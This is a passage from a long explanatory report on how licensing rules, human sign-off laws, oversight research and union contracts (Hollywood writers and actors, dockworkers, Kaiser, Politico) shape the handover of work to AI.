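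Driverless cars have so far had a better safety record than human drivers. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Regulators can count crashes per million miles more easily than bad therapy sessions, which may help explain why they have been more willing to license AI to drive than to provide therapy.

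Trucks have met more obstacles. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Federal rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to place warning triangles on the road, which is impossible when the cab is empty. Regulators refused to exempt Aurora in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025 that let it use flashing beacons instead. Until then, the triangle rule helped protect drivers' jobs, although legislators hadn't written it for that purpose.

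Other places still require a person on board. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a vehicle to remain under its driver's "effective control", which in practice rules out driverless operation, according to Ravindran and colleagues. New York permits tests only with a licensed person at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because the legislature didn't support it.

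### How many scans can one radiologist sign?

A license requirement usually determines who signs, but not how many cases each person signs. In Sweden, for example, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. A single radiologist then read each mammogram, except those with the highest scores, which two radiologists read.

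Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet*. Radiologists working with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer readings with the AI.

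If a radiologist can do 10,000 readings a year, a program that screens 100,000 women and reads each scan twice needs about 20 radiologists. With 44% fewer readings, it needs about 11. A licensed person still reads every image, so the program complies with the licensing law as fully as before.

The saving applies only in countries that use two readers, and American screening usually uses one. But American law would also let fewer physicians read the same number of exams, because federal mammography rules require each interpreting physician to read at least 960 exams every two years and set no maximum. Demand can also absorb the spare capacity. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reported that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

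Legislators can limit how much work each licensed person takes on. After reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratories were missing cervical cancers, the United States limited technologists who examine Pap smears to 100 slides a day. When machines began to pick out the suspicious areas, regulators advised laboratories to count a slide as half if the technologist checked only those areas, so one person could examine up to 200 a day. India bars an auditor from holding more than 20 company audits at once, not counting most small companies. A numerical limit slows the handover of work to AI much more than a rule that only requires a licensed person's signature, because a firm that wants to process twice as many cases has to hire twice as many licensed people. The limit also gives those people time to read carefully, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

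### Patients and paychecks

Licensing rules have two kinds of supporters. Some want to protect the public, and others want to protect their income.

There is some evidence that licensing protects people, but it is mixed. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American midwifery laws of the early twentieth century and found that requiring a license reduced deaths in childbirth by around 7%. But a 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found improvements in quality in only two of the 12 studies it considered. The danger is easier to see with chatbots. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over chatbot characters that posed as licensed doctors, and a reporter then got chatbots on five other sites to supply false Pennsylvania medical license numbers (White 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). A patient can't use a false number to look up a doctor and complain to a licensing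 board.

Evidence for the income motive is at least as good. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that American workers with a required license earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one. Some of that gap may exist because licensed workers are better, but keeping competitors out is probably a cause too. Illinois officials named both motives when they announced the state's AI therapy law, saying it would protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health providers (Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The social workers' association helped produce the law (Medical Design Development, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*), and both chambers passed it unanimously (Southern Illinois Now).

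In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, while the bootleggers had money at stake and kept following the issue after the public had lost interest. Licensing has both kinds of supporter, which makes it harder to repeal than a rule with only one.

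Better AI would also affect the two motives differently. If AI therapists or prescribers become safer than people, excluding them will no longer protect patients. But licensed staff will have more income at risk, because more employers would replace them if the law allowed it. A reservation could therefore stay in force for many years after its safety justification is gone. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged Utah's board in June to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The letter is reasonable given the evidence so far, but the college would have a financial reason to send a similar one even if the evidence for AI were excellent.

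The companies asking for exemptions have motives too, and their figures may be too high. Doctronic points to 125,000 preventable American deaths a year from people not taking their medication, and attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Nolla says one in three Americans live where health care is scarce. Even if the true numbers are lower, patients without a doctor gain less from a rule that only doctors may treat them. The public-protection argument is weakest for these patients, which helps explain why exemptions begin with refills and acne rather than surgery.

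Licensed people may not stay united either. A physician who owns a practice can profit by signing off on ten times as many cases, while a newly qualified physician finds fewer job openings. The owner would then defend the signature requirement but oppose any limit on how many cases one physician can sign. The profession could keep its legal monopoly while employing far fewer people.

### From sandbox to general permission

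Laws that reserve work for licensed people usually loosen in stages. A regulator first lets a few firms try the work in a regulatory sandbox, with a human checking everything. If the results are good, it grants a narrow exemption for easy cases, such as insurance claims on phones. Finally, the legislature opens the work generally to any firm that meets a standard. Driverless cars have gone through all three stages in parts of the United States.

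Utah's office says its agreements are mainly meant to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. But the trials leave out the difficult patients, for whom a doctor matters most. Nolla's app turns away minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of how well it could treat them, and a legislature couldn't rely on that record to extend the permission to them.

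In its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 new proposals and four possible long-term models. One model would license AI somewhat as the state licenses physicians, with FDA-evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Because a licensed AI would have no career to lose, the threat of losing the license would have to deter the company that earns money from the AI.

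Efforts to loosen the rules that reserve work for licensed people have stalled at every stage. Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, then tightened the entry conditions, and by 2025 most participants had left. In Congress, David Schweikert introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to let AI prescribe drugs where a state allows it and the FDA has approved the system. The 2023 bill did not advance. Seven states barred AI therapy before most companies had entered the market, and New York's governor could not get the legislature to allow robotaxis.

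A sandbox agreement is also temporary. Doctronic's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and Utah may extend an agreement twice, by 12 months each time. Unless the legislature or the licensing agency permanently changes the rule before the agreement ends, in October 2028 at the latest, a doctor will again have to approve each prescription renewal.

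## When the law requires a human to sign off, does the human still decide?

A doctor in Utah who has to approve an AI's prescription renewals might read each patient's history or just click "approve", and the signature looks the same either way. Other laws require a human to oversee automated decisions more generally, including those that don't need a license. Some of these laws do more than others to ensure that the person thinks about the decision.

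### What the law asks of the reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the person can ask for a human to review the decision.

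Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an insurer could have a clerk approve each of its AI's refusals and argue that a person had decided. Britain's data protection regulator rejects that argument. In guidance quoted in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), it states that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

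In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if someone at the lender signs off. But somebody still has to show how strongly the lender relied on the score, and a lender whose staff overrule one score in 50 could argue that they had considered them all.

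The EU's AI Act requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must usually confirm each match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the article doesn't require a person to look at every decision, and it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

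None of this binds firms yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed rules take effect in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, so Article 14 won't protect the customer with the burst pipe.

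California, Arizona and Texas go further than the GDPR for health insurance by requiring a clinician to decide medical denials, whereas the GDPR often leaves it to the customer to ask for a human decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part.

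### From 50 cases a day to 24,000

An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. If a reviewer takes no breaks, the daily load determines the time for each case.

| Cases per day | Time per case |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9 minutes 36 seconds |
| 400 | 72 seconds |
| 2,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| 24,000 | 1.2 seconds |

AI moves reviewers toward the lower rows of this table because it prepares cases faster than people can read them. A manager who sees reviewers approve nearly everything also has a reason to send them more cases.

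Disagreeing with the AI takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose a claims handler has to review 400 of the AI's refusals in an eight-hour day, 5% of them are wrong, and each objection takes ten minutes to document. A handler who catches all 20 errors spends 200 minutes documenting them, which leaves 42 seconds to read each file, compared with 72 seconds for a handler who approves every refusal.

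Better AI also makes human review harder, because people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, its reviewer is looking for something ten times rarer than that.

AI agents give people more to approve, since one task can involve dozens of actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each action "impossible by construction" for long tasks and recommends saving individual approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the rubber-stamping that a stream of approval requests produces "approval fatigue".

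### A hundred hours of doctors' time

The 1.2 seconds in the table comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. At Cigna, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, a computer compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor signed 121,000 of them.

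Cigna denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The company had organized the work so that the doctors had nothing to read. They weren't deferring to an impressive AI, since the software was a simple matching list more than a decade old.

Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials takes 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 74 doctors over the same period.

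The likely reason Cigna didn't hire them is that a real review would have cost more than it saved. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If regulators had enforced the rule strictly, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test, and there would have been no new review work.

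### Missing errors with confidence

Reviewers can also miss errors when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Of those who missed an error, 79% rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

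Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

In the experiment, participants who often used AI agents caught no more errors than those who rarely did. This offers little support for some people's expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Skilled programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, compared with 17% for beginners.

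Better displays may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers later tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they had missed an error. An employer might well adopt such an interface anyway because it saves reviewing time.

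These were small studies of volunteers who lost nothing by being wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks, so this research provides little evidence about professionals at work.

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. For example, police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

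American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, usually to detain them, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Green considers this another failure, because the judges' discretion made outcomes worse. But it also shows that people with secure authority and strong views of their own can keep making decisions after software arrives, even if a rule that keeps them in charge doesn't necessarily improve those decisions.

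The doctors in Utah's Doctronic trial, who didn't approve everything the AI recommended, are another exception. But they had a modest number of cases and knew the trial was closely watched, unlike a claims handler with a quota of 400 files.

### Does the skill fade?

A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognize a mistake. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep this knowledge through practice, and that they lose that practice when AI does the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice when one leaves out something important.

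The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

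The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study can't rule out other causes. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

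A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found sizable polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and afterwards performed about as well as they had before using it. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a moderate decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later got better results, but it studied only six people.

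A few months of AI assistance may or may not dull a doctor's skill. But all these doctors still held the instrument and examined the patient themselves. A claims handler who only approves refusals no longer does the underlying work, and a new recruit may never have done it. None of these studies measured the effect of spending several years only approving decisions.

### The person who takes the blame

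In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators faulted the driver but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

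An employee who serves as a crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's errors, gives a firm less protection from damages, because the firm is vicariously liable for a careless employee. The firm gets more protection when the penalty is dismissal, professional discipline or prosecution, which fall on individuals. For example, a doctor whose name is on 60,000 denial letters a month can lose their license, a penalty that can't be applied to software.

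A nominal reviewer can also help a firm or an agency adopt AI. Green says the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges kept their discretion. He argues that oversight rules make doubtful software look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the staff who use it. If he is right, requiring human approval can lead organizations to hand work to AI sooner, by addressing the main objection to doing so.

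### What it takes to make review real

The simplest remedy is a caseload cap, like the limit of 100 Pap smears a day for American laboratory technologists. A cap of 50 files a day would allow almost ten minutes for each file. In the programming experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error once they found it, so more time wouldn't necessarily have helped on the other tasks.

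Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when using designs that made them think first or wait for the advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so staff who are allowed to choose their software may not pick one.

Planting known errors among the AI's decisions tests the reviewers and also makes mistakes less rare. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags. The jump from 27.8% to 51.4% in the programming experiment is encouraging because it came after participants had learned what they had missed, but there was no comparison group without that feedback. If alertness fades after one correct task, the planted errors would have to be frequent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, along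 with breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, but warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

Recording reasons takes little effort, but requiring it can backfire. If reviewers have to give reasons only when they overrule the AI, the requirement discourages them from overruling it. If they have to give reasons every time, a language model can write them. The reasons can also be bad. When one patient appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a vitamin D test, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which was what the test was supposed to detect. The written reason did at least give the patient something to contest, and an outside reviewer later overturned the decision, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

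The cost of these remedies varies widely. Suppose a claim costs $40 to handle with staff and $4 with AI, as in the earlier invented example, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour.

| Kind of review | Review cost per claim | Total cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 72-second signature | $1.20 | $5.20 |
| Signature, plus a full blind decision on a random 10% | $5.20 | $9.20 |
| Ten minutes per claim, with one planted error per 20 claims | $10.50 | $14.50 |
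| Full blind decision on every claim | $40.00 | $44.00 |

The insurer could pay for ten minutes of tested review and still keep about 70% of what it saves by using AI. Having staff make a blind decision on every claim is the surest way to keep people deciding, but it removes the reason for using AI. It costs more than using staff alone, because the staff do all the work and the AI only gives a second opinion.

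But reducing the ten-minute review to a signature saves the insurer another $9.30 a claim, or $9.3 million a year on a million claims. Few firms would give that up unless the law made them, and a law that requires only human approval doesn't. Green proposes requiring government agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. Insurance regulators could similarly require insurers to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

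### Who writes the list?

A rule that requires only a signature leaves someone to blame, but it doesn't keep a person making the decisions once there are many cases. It may not even protect jobs, since Cigna needed just 100 hours of doctors' time to refuse 300,000 claims. A rule that also limits caseloads and tests reviewers could plausibly keep people deciding individual cases at a price most firms could afford, but nobody has yet shown this at scale with modern AI.

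Even then, the human could veto single cases but would have no say in how the firm operates. At Cigna, the most important choice was whether to put the nerve test on the list, and human executives made it after a presentation that set the savings against "a negative customer experience". Sign-off rules don't cover such choices. In a department at step 3, the AI would write the list and pick which cases a person sees. Careful, well-rested reviewers could approve or reject each of those cases without changing the list or how cases are picked. The human-director rule applies at a higher level of the firm, but it doesn't require the director to read the list.

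## What can workers stop by strike, contract or labor law?

A sign-off rule leaves managers to decide what the AI does, how many people stay and what they earn. Workers can bargain over all of this if they have a union and the employer can't easily do without them. American employers generally have to negotiate with a union about how new technology affects its members' pay and conditions, but if talks reach a genuine deadlock, employers can usually go ahead without an agreement. Unions therefore try to write limits on AI into the collective agreement, which an arbitrator can enforce until it expires.

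Hollywood has the most detailed contracts. Its writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, over pay and streaming as well as AI. In 2026 the writers' and actors' unions renewed their contracts without a strike. Each time they bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services.

### No discount for an AI draft

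Screenwriters earn much less for revising a script than for writing one. They feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to fix them, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains.

Article 72 of the writers' 2023 agreement, printed in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), removes most of a studio's incentive to start from an AI draft. AI is not a person, so it can't be a "writer", and its output doesn't count as "literary material", the contract's term for work that earns pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must disclose where it came from and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. If a screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000 (invented figures), the clause eliminates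 the $60,000 the studio would have saved on the first writer's fee by using an AI draft, though the studio might still save time.

Under the contract, the studio can't require a writer to use a program that generates script material, but it can require one that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent, and the result then counts as the writer's own work. The contract therefore protects the writer's fee better than it protects human writing, because a writer with permission could let AI do most of the work and still collect full pay.

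Article 72 doesn't expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script that no writer has worked on. Copyright is probably the bigger obstacle, because American law doesn't protect a work without a human author. The article also doesn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and both sides reserved their rights on this.

### Scanning an actor

Actors faced a different problem, because a studio can keep using a digital copy of an actor after the actor's job ends. During the 2023 strike, leaders of their union, SAG-AFTRA, claimed that the studios wanted to use copies of background actors forever without consent or pay. *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* denied this and described a proposal that limited the use of each copy to the film the actor was hired for, unless the actor agreed to other uses.

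The settlement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to give notice, normally 48 hours, before creating a digital replica with an actor's participation. The actor must consent in a separately signed or initialed passage. New uses require a "reasonably specific" description and the actor's consent, but changes that leave the scene substantially as scripted or performed don't require consent. Using the replica in another film requires separate consent and a separate negotiation.

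If a producer uses the replica for scenes that the actor would otherwise have played in person, it generally owes the actor's daily rate for the days the work would have taken, plus any residuals (payments for later showings). For example, if an actor who earns $1,200 a day films for one day and the replica replaces another four days of work, the producer owes $6,000, the same as for five days on set. The producer may still save on crew, travel and locations. Actors get nothing extra if they are on large flat fees or if their guaranteed pay already covers the additional days.

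The union contract also covers a certain number of background actors' jobs in each scene, and producers can't use digital replicas to avoid filling them. Beyond that number, producers can add people digitally, for example to fill the rest of a stadium.

Requiring consent ends secret scanning and last-minute demands on set, but many actors will still have to choose between the scan and the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, confirms that a producer may refuse to hire someone who declines to be scanned. A star can probably decline and keep the part, but an extra who declines competes with others who will agree.

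If a producer misuses an actor's replica, the actor can go to arbitration, but only for money. The arbitrator can't order the producer to cut the scene.

### "Significant additional value"

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character who looks human but isn't recognizable as any particular actor. No individual actor can refuse consent to its use, so the union has to object on behalf of everyone who might have played the part. The 2023 contract gave SAG-AFTRA only notice and a chance to bargain over payment, "if any".

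The question of synthetic performers became urgent in 2025, when a London-based company promoted an AI "actress" called Tilly Norwood. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it, because their own use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

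The parties settled on a vaguer rule, which appears in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers state that they have no plans to give a human actor's part to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value compared with both an actor in person and a digital replica of a real actor. They must also notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor would have earned.

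The comparison with a replica prevents a producer from justifying a synthetic by arguing that a stunt is too dangerous for any human. A replica could usually perform the stunt as well as a synthetic could, and the actor behind the replica has to consent and usually gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there was very little difference between what the two can do.

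Damages deter a producer from replacing an actor only if they are large enough. Suppose an actor would cost $100,000 for a role, a synthetic performer would cost $10,000, and the producer thinks it has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages could not exceed the actor's pay, the synthetic's expected cost would be at most $60,000, and the producer would use it. Damages would have to exceed $180,000 to make the actor cheaper. The Tilly Tax would have had a more certain effect, because the producer would have paid $110,000 for the synthetic every time.

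The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland considers the uncertainty "itself a deterrent", and he expects each dispute to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. But the deterrent may not last, because producers will learn from the first few awards what an arbitrator accepts, and later producers could copy any argument that succeeded. A large studio can also afford a test case more easily than the actor who lost the part.

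The 2026 deal tightened several of the rules on replicas:

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from ordinary footage, without a scan | Coverage unclear | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Changes that stay within what was "scripted" | No limit on which script counts | Only a script the actor had by the last day of filming the scene |
| Replica the producer didn't create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a live actor would get them |
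| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Reason for scanning an actor | None required | An "articulable business reason", which the producer need not volunteer |
| Replica at work during a strike | No specific rule | Barred where its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The strike rule protects the union's power to win all the others. If studios could keep filming with replicas, a walkout would cost them much less. But the rule covers replicas, not synthetics, and it could be hard to enforce during a strike. In its guidance on the 2023 deal, SAG-AFTRA (2023) explained that most terms of its old contract still applied after termination, but the arbitration clause did not. If the same happened in the next strike, the union would need another way to enforce the ban.

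### Four years without another round

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) gained much less on AI in 2026. Its new contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one duty. Under the contract text (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the guild if it sells an outside company the right to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on writers' scripts. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the license and any payment, but it doesn't have to agree to pay.

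TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that the studios refused to set a price because none of them was about to start such a partnership. Disney had made a deal with OpenAI, but it ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The notice rule also might not cover private models, since they aren't public-facing. In 2024, for example, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a private model on its film library for Lionsgate's own use.

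The guild also prioritized its health plan, whose reserves had fallen by $122 million in two years. Fewer productions meant fewer employed writers and lower contributions, while medical costs kept rising. The studios offered $280 million in new contributions and wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three. A union has to divide its limited bargaining power between AI and its members' other needs, and it has less of that power when its industry is shrinking.

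The fall in employment also shows a limit of the AI clauses, which set the terms of each writing job but don't oblige a studio to make any particular number of films. A few other provisions protect jobs directly. The WGA (2026) lists an extension of the rule that certain series employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. Like a limit on how many cases one radiologist may read, that rule ties the amount of work to a number of people.

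The actors also accepted a four-year contract. It runs until June 30, 2030, according to Screen Daily (2026), and the writers' contract runs until May 1 of that year. American unions usually promise not to strike while a contract is in force. If synthetic actors become cheap and convincing in 2028, the actors' union will have to rely on the wording it agreed to in 2026, though it can still bargain over individual productions.

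Hollywood's directors reached their own agreement in 2026. It reinforces their creative authority over AI-generated footage and sets up employer-funded training, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers.

### How studios have used AI since the strikes

Studios have mainly adopted AI where the contracts limit it least. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* contained the company's first finished footage made with generative AI, a shot of a collapsing building. It took about a tenth of the time that ordinary visual effects would have taken. The writers' and actors' rules don't cover such a shot, and visual effects artists have much weaker union protection.

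Synthetic leading actors were still hypothetical at the big studios when the 2026 deal was made. The contracts may be the reason, but the technology's limits, uncertain copyright and the risk that audiences would object could also explain this, and nobody can separate these causes yet. A better test will come once synthetic performers are good enough that a studio would clearly use them if the contract allowed it.

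Outside film and television, an actor's consent has already failed to protect other actors. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* added an AI version of Darth Vader's voice with the approval of James Earl Jones's estate. SAG-AFTRA filed a labor complaint, arguing that the company had failed to bargain before replacing the work of actors who imitate the voice. The estate could approve the use of Jones's voice, but it had no reason to protect the actors who made a living imitating it.

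### One worker for each new crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have won stricter limits on technology than Hollywood workers have. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024 and settled its dispute over automation the following January. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. Employers may add semi-automated cranes under agreed conditions, including hiring a worker for each additional crane.

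The staffing requirement limits the savings from a crane even when the crane works perfectly. Suppose a port buys 20 semi-automated cranes that five operators could run. If it has to add 20 workers, it can't pay for the cranes by cutting the crew. It can still gain by moving more containers, so its incentive to automate depends on whether it has more cargo to move.

Dockworkers could win this because a ship at anchor costs money every day and most of its cargo has no quick alternative route. An insurer would have less to fear from a walkout by claims staff if the AI could settle most claims that week. The dock contract also allows a good deal of technology. The US Government Accountability Office (2024) found some form of automation at all ten of the country's largest container ports.

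### A hospital group and a news company

In 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, agreed with an alliance of unions representing 62,000 workers to include workers at every stage of AI adoption, from choosing the problem to designing the tool and training staff. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive agreement of its kind at a major American health care employer. A small group of senior people sets the overall strategy, and thousands of local teams look for problems that AI could solve.

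Researchers found that Kaiser's workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it. The agreement may therefore speed up adoption, and both sides could see that as a success. Nurses who help choose a tool can reject one that creates work or endangers patients. Participation gives them a say in how AI is introduced, but it doesn't give them the power to keep AI out altogether.

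In newsrooms, the main dispute is over who writes and checks the text. The union contract at the American news company Politico required 60 days' notice and bargaining before AI materially changed members' duties, and it required human oversight when AI was used for news. In August 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic convention, and it later offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports from its journalism. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both products violated the contract. The arbitrator contrasted AI's speed with the accuracy and accountability expected of human journalists.

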